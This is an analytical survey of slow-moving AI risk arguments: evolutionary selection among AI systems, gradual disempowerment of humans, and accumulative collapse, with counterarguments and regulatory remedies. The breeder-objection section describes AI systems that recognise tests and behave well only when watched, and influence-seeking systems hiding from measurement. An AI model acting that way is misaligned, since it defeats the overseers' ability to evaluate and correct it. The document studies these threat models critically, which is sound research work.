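The length of a period is just as important. 255 periods take longer than the United States has existed if each is a year, but less than five years if each is a week. Hendrycks emphasises that AI systems could go through generations extremely quickly, since software can change in minutes. But a new version still needs computer chips, electricity and usually customers before it can make up a large share of the systems in use, so new versions will often spread much more slowly than software can change.

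The growth rates would not stay constant either. Rivals might copy whatever made the type successful, or a scandal might drive its customers away. The calculation also assumes that the type spreads because it ignores the safety rule. If it spreads because it is cheap, developers could make a safe version just as cheap, and the advantage would disappear. Anyone who uses selection to predict disaster therefore has to show how much the harmful trait itself contributes to the type's success.

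### The substrate-needs argument

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have applied the idea of selection to the physical parts of AI as well as to its behaviour. They call their conclusion "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the material that a system consists of. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machinery run by AI will eventually maintain and reproduce itself without human labour.
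2. Its hardware and software will vary, and parts whose effects on their surroundings help them to last and multiply will become more common.
3. Machines do best in conditions that differ from those people need.
4. No control system, however intelligent, can predict and correct all the effects that such machinery has on the world.

Therefore the machinery will gradually change the environment to suit itself, until people can no longer live in it.

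Landry and Ellen's argument is unusual because it makes the AI's goals almost irrelevant. Even an AI that wanted to protect people would consist of parts, and selection among those parts would continue whatever the AI wanted. Critch's story also ends with machines using up what people need to live, but the companies in it pursue production, while Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't require anything to pursue a goal.

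Premise 3 is the most secure, because machines have no use for crops and oxygen corrodes many metals. Premise 1 is not yet true, since people still build and repair the mines, factories and power stations that AI depends on, but continued progress in robotics could change that.

Premise 4 is much weaker than it looks. Like the theorem that no program can always tell whether another program is harmful, it can lead people to conclude wrongly that control must fail because it cannot be complete. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting who will open a window. To keep people alive, a control system would have to hold temperature, air, water and food supplies within certain limits, and people know how to measure all of these. It could miss many other effects without endangering anyone.

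A defender could reply that selection would also act on the parts of the control system, until it no longer protected people. The argument then depends on premise 2 and on how strong selection is. A computer can check that a copied program matches the original exactly, and a factory can discard parts that depart from the design. If almost no variation passes from one generation to the next, selection can have little effect. An animal's cells can also compete with one another, and cancer results when the body's controls fail, but it rarely kills animals before they are old enough to reproduce. A machine civilisation would have to keep control for far longer than an animal lives, so even rare failures could matter. The outcome therefore depends on how often failures occur and how well the machinery repairs them, which nobody has estimated. The argument identifies a possible danger over a very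 long time, but it does not show that extinction is inevitable.

### The breeder objection

People still largely decide which AI systems to build, copy and switch off. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that it becomes less like evolution in the wild the more people direct it. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures only when nobody is choosing which ones reproduce. Breeding is a better comparison for AI. According to Human Progress, dogs have evolved for thousands of years, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression.

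Christiano has also used the comparison with selective breeding to argue against the claim that training is like evolution. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and obedient, the result would probably be friendly and obedient humans, at least up to about present levels of ability. The method might fail only for minds far more capable than ours.

Hendrycks replies that breeders under competition are not really free to choose. A company that selects its AI for profit to avoid bankruptcy is passing on market pressure. Boudry disagrees about the effect of that pressure. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Foresight Institute's summary of one of his talks, says AI systems are unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry even in a highly competitive race. Customers do want systems that obey them, which supports his view, but selecting for a trait also brings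 any harm that comes with it. Bulldogs have trouble breathing because people bred them for flat faces, and a company can similarly get an AI that obeys it perfectly but harms everyone else.

Breeders can only remove a trait they can detect. They can see that a dog bites, but deception is harder to spot. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished deception for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because people who can avoid getting caught behave well when someone is watching. Volkswagen's cars similarly met pollution limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. An AI system that recognised a test could also pass by behaving well only during the test, and selection would then make that ability more common.

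In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the difference between breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. In an ecosystem, evolving AI might become dangerous long before it surpassed human intelligence. In his 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. He considers it a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence, which depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

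The objection therefore works best against Hendrycks, as long as people control copying and can see what they are selecting. It is much weaker against Christiano's story about measurement, in which people choose AI systems throughout but use the wrong measure. Influence-seeking systems would be hard to breed out if they could hide. In the production web, humans are in charge until they decide that supervision costs too much. Landry and Ellen's argument begins after the machinery no longer needs people to breed it, so the best reply is that people need not let development get that far.

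### Regulation and coordination

Rules can change which systems succeed. In the growth example, a tax or licensing rule that cut the unsafe type's growth from 12 to 9 per cent would make its share shrink, because the other type grows by 10 per cent. If the unsafe type grew by 50 per cent, the rule would have to remove more than 40 percentage points of growth, and companies would have much more to gain by evading it. Governments therefore have the best chance of succeeding where safety costs little, which is one reason to develop cheaper safety methods as well as stricter rules.

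Aviation shows that rules can work in a competitive industry. Hendrycks reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over about 20 years under a regulator that approves new aircraft before they enter service. Airlines compete fiercely, but none can gain an advantage by flying an unapproved plane. Regulators learned many of those rules from crashes, but Hendrycks warns that rules for AI would have to come before a disaster. Safety is also easier to measure in aviation, because a crash is hard to hide. In Christiano's story, a regulator might judge its own success by the number of reported incidents, and companies could satisfy it by reporting fewer.

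International competition is harder to regulate. Critch imagines some countries attracting automated companies with looser rules, while stricter countries loosen theirs or lose influence. War would make this worse. Hendrycks describes leaders who believe giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They might accept the risk even though their enemies would reason the same way and take it too.

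States have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with imperfect results. Shulman's point that a few governments hold most of the power is encouraging, because a small group can monitor one another and punish cheating more easily than thousands of companies can. An agreement would be easier still to enforce if it covered things outsiders can observe, such as large data centres or factories that run without people. Limits on pollution and land and water use would also address the physical harm at the end of Critch's scenario and in Landry and Ellen's argument, whichever process caused it.

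Governments could allow some competition, but they would have to keep the gains from unsafe AI small enough for regulation to offset, and act before the companies they regulate become too important to shut down. They would also have to keep wanting to protect people, which may be less certain once governments no longer depend on people's work and taxes.

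## Gradual disempowerment

Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. An army needs healthy recruits, and a shop needs customers with wages to spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could remove this need by doing almost everything people do, but more cheaply. People would then slowly lose their influence, even if no AI system tried to take power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the paper in January 2025 and presented a shorter version that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the argument in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

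### The six claims

The argument has six claims.

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
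4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case, they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

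Kulveit and colleagues count that result as an existential catastrophe.

The difference between explicit and implicit influence matters most. A customer who stops buying a bakery's bread influences it explicitly. Its staff influence it implicitly, because the bakery needs them to be well enough to work and able to get there by six in the morning. Its owner therefore has a reason to want clinics and buses even if no employee asks for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

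| | Explicit influence | Implicit influence | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Buying, investing, bargaining over pay | Companies need workers | Labour and management |
| Culture | Choosing what to read, watch and repeat | Ideas need people to remember them and pass them on | Writers, performers, companions |
| State | Voting, protesting, going to court | Rulers need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | The tax base, the civil service, the army |

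Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A leader is more likely to respect an election result if ignoring it would make officials stop working and soldiers stop obeying. People could therefore keep all their formal rights but achieve less with them.

### How well aligned societies are now

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defends the claim that societies are fairly well aligned despite their wars, famines and pollution. It argues in a footnote that humanity has grown in number, become richer and lived longer, so its systems must serve people on balance. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have done abhorrent things, including genocide, but argue that these states still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. A state run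 by AI might not have that limit.

But being useful protects people less than the argument suggests. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Slaveholders in the American South needed the people they enslaved, and those people's lives were terrible. Slaveholders had a reason to keep them alive and working, but being needed gives workers power only if they can refuse to work, and slaveholders used the law and whippings to prevent that.

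Many pensioners also live fairly well without paid work, and many countries spend more on them than on almost anyone else. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners have votes, savings and working relatives, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. That is probably right, but it shows that people can have influence for reasons other than their own usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that a large part of people's influence comes from their usefulness, though nobody knows how much influence would remain without it.

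Some people think the first claim is also too optimistic about the present because the institutions meant to notice and correct the problem were already failing before AI arrived. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. Voters' ability to understand complicated policies may be falling too. According to America's National Center for Education Statistics, the share of adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023.

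If this is right, disempowerment could happen faster and be harder to reverse than Kulveit and colleagues expect, since most of their remedies rely on working institutions. But the evidence is from one country, and other researchers dispute how to interpret Gilens and Page's data, because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. Literacy is also only a rough indicator of whether a society can govern itself. The evidence is a reason to repair institutions early, but it does not show that people have already lost control of them.

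### The economy

Most working-age people live mainly on wages. Because companies make what sells, the need for labour also gives ordinary people influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over some kinds of work and left people to do others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also do whatever new work appeared.

If wages shrank, spending power would move to whoever received the income instead. Companies could sell to the owners of AI, or to other companies that wanted chips, electricity and robots. The economy might keep growing while a shrinking share of it produced food, homes or anything else for people. No one would have to plan this, because a company that kept its human staff would have higher costs than its rivals. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that tries to change direction against its AI's advice and sees the share price fall sharply,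 because the AI's strategy was far better than the board's.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. He expects wealth to become dangerously concentrated among a few people, but he does not expect everyone to be disempowered.

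This reply is strong for humanity as a whole but much weaker for a family whose only valuable asset is its ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why most people are in that position. Nobody can accumulate brains, so the ability to work is spread widely, whereas capital is concentrated and the ownership of AI even more so. A country could protect every property right and still leave most citizens without an income.

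Duvenaud doubts that even the owners would be secure. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings lost their absolute power and became figureheads. He thinks that people who owned a vast machine economy without understanding it or producing anything themselves could lose their property in a similar way.

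However, the aristocrats lost their lead to other people, and many of their descendants are still rich. The aristocrats also held most of their wealth in land, while a modern investor can own a small part of thousands of companies and profit from whichever ones grow. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small share of the income forever. His comparison is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can lose everything.

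### Culture

Ideas have always needed people who found them worth remembering and lived long enough to pass them on. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Many very harmful ideas have still spread, but an idea that killed everyone who held it would disappear with them.

AI could remove a culture's need to keep people alive and productive. If AI systems wrote most texts, made most films and exchanged ideas with one another, a culture could flourish without doing anything for people, and could even outlast them. Davidson, who is sceptical of much of the argument, accepts that cultural evolution would become more dangerous without this limit.

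People could lose influence over culture long before that. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with humans as artists and companions. A media company could use AI to find out what keeps each viewer watching, and a companion that never gets tired or annoyed could replace friends who sometimes disagree. This is Ammann's value change problem on a larger scale. People would still choose what to watch and whom to talk to, but companies would increasingly influence what they wanted.

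Davidson replies that people with money would still decide which culture sells. He adds that people harmed by AI products would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This copying could limit harms that show quickly and affect only some people, as gambling does. It would work less well for a harm that took a generation to appear or affected almost everyone, because there would be few flourishing people to copy. His reply also assumes that people keep their money, so the cultural argument depends partly on the economic one.

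*Memetic Capture* (2026) reverses that order and calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral", because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommender systems have already shifted election results, which is hard to establish because people who see more extreme material may have been looking for it. Culture affects politics, but the process could just as easily start in the economy, since an employer can replace its staff with AI without any change in its values.

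### The state

A modern state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. Duvenaud thinks this explains much of the rise of liberal democracy, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. The history is more mixed, since India became a democracy when most of its citizens were poor and could not read, and the Soviet Union educated its people without letting them choose their government.

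Rulers' dependence on people limits what they can do, even where it doesn't produce democracy. Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos lost power in 1986 after much of his army deserted him. Automated forces would not desert a ruler unless someone had designed them to refuse unlawful orders.

Duvenaud also expects AI to change how governments treat protest. Today most people have jobs, which limits how often they can block roads, and the economy needs them to move freely. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had no work, they would have far more time to protest, and the state would lose little by restricting their movements. Governments that did so might then outcompete those that respected civil liberties. In his account, this competition would push any party in office in the same direction, so no particular party has to seize power.

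The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Rulers who do not need taxpayers have less reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would similarly have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where citizens have little say in how the country is run but governments have spent oil money on health care, schools and large numbers of public jobs.

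Rentier states vary widely in how much wealth and political power their citizens have. In Equatorial Guinea, oil enriched the ruling family while much of the population stayed poor. Qatar's citizens are among the world's richest people but have very little political power. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969, put much of the revenue into a public fund and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes, so the state never became as independent of them as one funded mainly by AI could be.

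These differences suggest that resource money does not determine how a government treats its people. The institutions that exist when the money arrives probably matter a great deal, which gives democracies a reason to set rules for AI revenue early. But oil states are only a partial precedent, because they all still need human soldiers, police and officials. A state that also used AI for those jobs would depend on people less than any government ever has.

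Democracies can also legislate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes rules for AI agents' legal liability, says briefly that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked why no politician would win by promising to feed starving voters instead of spending everything on AI. Duvenaud answered that politicians will promise to protect jobs but will have no workable way to slow automation without their country falling behind others.

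A government that could not slow automation could still tax it, and voters would have a strong reason to demand this. Legislation is a good protection only as long as those in power cannot ignore an election result without losing the tax revenue, officials or soldiers they need. Democracies therefore have their best chance of protecting people while governments still depend on those people.

### How the systems could worsen one another

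Each of these problems seems to have a solution in another part of society, but the economy, the state and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time. Kulveit makes this objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He accepts that each solution is reasonable on its own. The state can support people who lose their wages, a democratic culture can resist a state that stops responding to its citizens, and people can spend their money on something better if the culture becomes harmful. Kulveit compares this pattern of replies to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always somewhere else.

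Redistribution is the clearest case. If AI replaces most workers, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would keep their spending power, so companies would still have a reason to make what people want. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. Workers who dislike an employer can look for another one, but these citizens would have to change the government or leave the country.

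Duvenaud adds that a fixed budget for such payments would set people against one another, because each group could get more only if another got less. The government would have to decide who deserved support, and people might attack each other's way of life to protect their own payments. He concedes that this need not happen if people can win a larger total budget.

Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, is a small example of dependence on public payments. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised much larger payments, though he has mostly been unable to deliver them. A government can reduce such an income when money is short, but Alaskans could punish it for doing so. They had jobs as well as votes, while a population without work would have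 to rely on its votes alone.

A government could reduce this dependence by giving people shares in AI companies instead of yearly payments. Taking property away is usually harder than cutting a budget, although a government could still tax the shares, and people who were allowed to sell them could end up with nothing.

The three systems could also reinforce one another through lobbying. Companies that gain from replacing people would have more money to influence laws and public opinion, and favourable laws would make them richer still. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that attempts to regulate one system through another will fail because the correcting system is short-sighted in the same way.

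These loops do not have to end in a complete loss of influence. Suppose an initial change costs people an amount *L* of their influence, and the effects on the other systems then come back and cost them a further *g* × *L*. If each later round is also *g* times the one before, the total loss is

*L* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *L* ÷ (1 − *g*), if *g* is less than 1.

If the initial loss is 4 percentage points and *g* is 0.5, the total is 8 points. If *g* is 0.9, the total is 40 points. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *g* is above zero, but their conclusion holds only if *g* is close to 1 or higher, and nobody has measured it. It could also change over time, since a crisis that frightened voters might lower it for a while. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses sociology to question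 the mechanisms in these gradual scenarios.

### From relative to absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions but may still become richer. In absolute disempowerment, they control fewer resources than before, and eventually perhaps too few to live on.

People's total income can rise for a long time while their share of the economy's income falls. If the economy grows 1,000-fold and their share drops from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, they still have ten times the income they had before. Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period in which goods and services become very cheap and most people feel no pressure to object. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce again.

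Relative disempowerment could become absolute through competition for land, because nobody can produce much more of it. Suppose all land were for rent, and people and machine-run businesses spent the same fraction of their income on it. With 1 per cent of total income, people could rent only 1 per cent of the land, even if they were ten times richer in other ways. For 8 billion people, that would be about 160 square metres each, less than a tenth of the cropland per person today. People would bid more for land because they need it to survive, but even if they spent their entire income on it while the businesses spent a tenth of theirs, they would get only about 9 per cent.

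This calculation leaves out ownership. People own or govern nearly all the world's usable land now, and landowners can refuse a high offer. High prices would hurt renters but make landowners richer. New technology could also let people grow far more food in less space. For relative disempowerment to become absolute, then, people would have to sell their land, lose it through taxes or debt, or live under a state that no longer respects their claim to it.

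Duvenaud describes how cultural change and state action could lead to people losing their land. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre. The government, or the rest of society, comes to see this as criminally decadent because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving, so taking the land would seem just. This is possible, but it requires a large change in moral beliefs as well as economic growth, and Duvenaud calls it one of the less clear parts of the story.

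Looking after people might also cost very little. In an economy 1,000 times as large as today's, giving everyone today's average income would take about one-thousandth of all output, as long as the price of basic goods did not rise. The share would be larger if land and energy became much more expensive, but a society with only a mild preference for keeping people alive would still pay it. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why even that preference would disappear, or why the people who still had it would have no resources.

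Poverty rarely kills everyone, so extinction would also require the machine economy to take or ruin the resources that every surviving community depended on. Kulveit and colleagues say that human flourishing requires substantial resources and that a permanent, global loss of influence "could plausibly" lead to extinction. This is reasonable over a long future, but the six claims support a loss of influence much better than they support extinction.

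Permanent disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives and no one is poor. A useful test from Sienicki and Sienicki is whether people can still shape important objectives through their institutions, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. 80,000 Hours notes that some apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems running a society in which people are happy, so some people might not mind failing this test.

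The argument is strongest in predicting that most people would lose bargaining power. It becomes weaker with each further claim: that all people would lose influence, that the loss would be permanent, and that it would lead to their deaths. Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, particularly doubt that all people would lose influence, because the few who remained in charge could use well-aligned AI to protect themselves. Kulveit and Krueger think competition and institutions would constrain even those few.

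### The authors' remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. One is for researchers to measure how much influence people and AI systems have over the economy, culture and politics, and to agree in advance which changes would count as warning signs. This is the easiest of the four and would help settle some disagreements about the others, but the warnings are useful only if people can still act on them.

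Governments could also limit how much influence AI gains by requiring human oversight of some decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. People could develop cultural norms that support human agency. These limits would cost money, and a country that required a person to approve every decision might fall behind one that did not. The person might also end up approving whatever the AI recommended. Taxes are more promising in this respect because a government can tax a company's profits without slowing its decisions, though companies may move to countries with lower taxes.

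A third approach is to strengthen people's control directly. Better democratic processes and AI systems that people can understand would help. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for the person to follow. A good delegate could let people compete without giving up their aims, but it would be another system they had to trust, and richer people could probably afford better ones.

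The last kind of remedy is research into what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society, including its institutions and AI systems, serving human values even when no single participant controls it. Of the four remedies, this one addresses their argument most directly but is the least developed. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

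## Accumulating harms that end in collapse or takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which people could live comfortably for decades while losing influence. AI might instead make society steadily more fragile, through fraud, unemployment, surveillance and cyberattacks, until an emergency that society would once have survived destroys it. This could happen without a superintelligence or a fully automated economy.

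### Decisive and accumulative risk

The main statement of this argument is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligence is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

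Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to compare the paperclip maximiser with an accumulative catastrophe. The paperclip maximiser is a single source of disruption that can reach almost everything, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many separate AI systems each disturb one part of society, such as the news or the stock market. The disturbances spread and strengthen one another, and society becomes less able to correct new ones. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission makes much difference.

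Testing one product for one kind of harm could miss such a process, for two reasons that Chin (2025) describes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Some harms are second-order, as when automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. Others are non-linear, meaning minor failures interact and do far more damage together than any would alone.

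Kasirzadeh also wants to connect researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, with those who study extinction. The two groups usually work apart. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that the concerns of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru are not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some present harms could be the early part of an existential catastrophe, though Kasirzadeh does not think all of them are.

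### The perfect storm

Her main example is a scenario she calls the "perfect storm". It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere and five kinds of harm have been growing for years.

1. AI systems fill public debate with convincing fakes and tailor propaganda to each person. Anyone they have fooled once is easier to fool again.
2. Criminals break into homes through connected fridges and mirrors, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell a real message from a friend from a forgery.
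3. Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and lose trust in their institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
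5. Constant data collection has made breaches of privacy routine, and AI profiling singles some people out for unfair treatment.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots begin. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Each government is too busy at home to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

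The hypothesis is that even a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but an attack on three continents' power grids would be a grave emergency even for a healthy one. To see why weakness matters in a simpler case, suppose that shocks of size *s* or larger arrive on average once every *s* years. A society that can absorb any shock smaller than 100 will meet one it cannot absorb about once a century. If accumulated harms reduce its limit to 10, it will meet one about once a decade, although the shocks are no worse than before.

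Some of the five harms would also partly offset one another. Constant surveillance is bad for freedom, but it could help police find people planning an attack. In the scenario, companies keep separate systems for the American and Chinese blocs, which should make it harder for one failure to spread to both. Kasirzadeh shows how the harms could make each other worse, but nobody has worked out whether those effects would outweigh the offsetting ones. She accepts that the hypothesis needs testing and suggests computer simulations.

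### Collapse compared with disempowerment

Writers often discuss the accumulative hypothesis together with gradual disempowerment because both are slow. They describe very different societies.

| | Decisive takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI required | A superintelligence | Many more limited systems | Systems that can do almost all human work |
| What builds up | Perhaps nothing that people notice | Damage to security, trust and the economy | Dependence on AI and loss of bargaining power |
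| Living standards beforehand | Could be normal | Fall for many people | Could rise for a long time |
| Final event | A seizure of power | A shock that society cannot absorb | None needed |
| What remains to be shown | That AI could win | That survivors could never rebuild | That people could never regain influence |

The ICML position paper on gradual disempowerment predicts "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence", which could happen without any blackouts. A society losing influence this way might be prosperous and have little reason to worry until it was too late, whereas people in the perfect storm scenario would know that something was wrong. Backup generators and paper records would help in that scenario, but they would not help citizens whose government no longer needed them.

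A collapse could interrupt gradual disempowerment. AI runs on electricity and on chips from a few complicated factories, so a country that lost them would need human workers, officials and soldiers again. Although the collapse would be terrible, people would regain influence, so the probabilities of the two outcomes do not simply add up.

### Ord's single decisive event

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis seems to conflict with Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Ord treats such a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. He says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed.

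If "decisive" means quick, Ord's view is too narrow, because a slow loss of influence could destroy humanity's future as completely as a war. But the word could also mean that humanity passes a point after which its future is lost. A process that takes a century can have such a point, even if nobody notices it at the time. Ord contrasts the sudden danger of nuclear weapons with gradual climate change, so he does not assume that every threat is sudden.

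Even a point of no return may be hard to find. Suppose that a society suffers ten setbacks, and each one removes a fifth of its remaining chance of eventual recovery. After all ten, the chance has fallen from 100 per cent to about 11 per cent. No setback lowers it by more than 20 percentage points, so the future is not lost at any single moment. Dating the catastrophe to when the chance reaches zero would place it after most of the loss had already happened.

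Similarly, preventing either the attack on the power grids or enough of the earlier damage would have saved society in the scenario for the time being. The attack looks decisive because the collapse comes straight after it. Ord's definition is a reasonable way to decide whether an existential catastrophe has occurred, but a poor guide to when people should try to prevent one.

### What would make a collapse permanent?

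Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can be global, but world output passed its 2019 level in 2021, so it gives little reason to think the disruption would be permanent.

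Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to an existential catastrophe into steps and ask for a separate argument for each. A dangerous use of AI must have serious effects, those effects must spread, and attempts to stop them must fail. After the resulting catastrophe, people's efforts to preserve what they have and recover what they have lost must also fail. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm is mostly about the earlier steps. On the last step, she says that recovery would be extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she does not explain what would stop people from rebuilding over the following centuries.

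Survivors would have a very long time to try to recover. If they had a 20 per cent chance of starting a lasting recovery in each century, the chance of no such recovery after 5,000 years would be about one in 70,000. If they also had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each century, extinction would come first about one time in 21. A permanent collapse therefore requires something that keeps the chance of recovery close to zero or makes extinction much more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, which makes it easier.

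The connectedness of the modern world is one reason for pessimism about recovery, because a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to help. When the Western Roman Empire fell, other societies kept much of its learning and later passed it on. But people in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico developed farming and cities largely independently, and survivors of a modern collapse would start with libraries, improved crops and huge amounts of refined metal. They would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the first industrial societies had, which might slow them down or force them to industrialise differently.

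A more plausible obstacle to recovery is a cause that outlasts the collapse. An engineered disease could persist in animals and keep returning. A dictatorship could use automated weapons and surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival society. Further disasters could also arrive faster than people could recover from earlier ones. Each of these could make a temporary collapse permanent, but each needs separate evidence, because the size of the original disruption doesn't show that any of them would happen.

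### Conflict, mobilisation and backlash

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that slow scenarios leave out people's resistance. He thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and treat the public as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it.

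Jedlička expects AI to create opposing political groups. Its employees, investors and suppliers would defend it, while people who had lost work or independence would organise against it. He also thinks people could react to advanced AI before it exists. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, which can ruin a sound bank. In the same way, a society that believed superintelligence was near might restrict AI or start fighting over it, so a widely believed forecast of disaster could prevent the disaster. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough a "social singularity".

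His criticism is partly unfair, because both accounts include resistance. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, and her diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolution and expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent it. But resistance in both accounts always fails or makes matters worse, and Jedlička is right that this needs an explanation.

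Partial resistance could make a large difference. Suppose each round of lost influence causes another *g* times as large, as in the feedback loop between the economy, culture and the state. If *g* is 1.1, the losses grow without limit. If resistance reverses a fifth of each later round, the effective value falls to 0.88, and an initial loss of 4 percentage points leads to a total loss of about 33. But if resistance also provokes a crackdown that raises *g* to 1.5, the effective value is 1.2 and the losses again grow without limit.

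Jedlička thinks backlash could halt AI development, but he does not predict that it would save humanity. A government could suppress the backlash and strengthen the existing order for decades. The backlash could also lead to a revolution, or to a violent reaction against the people trying to restrain AI. He allows that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

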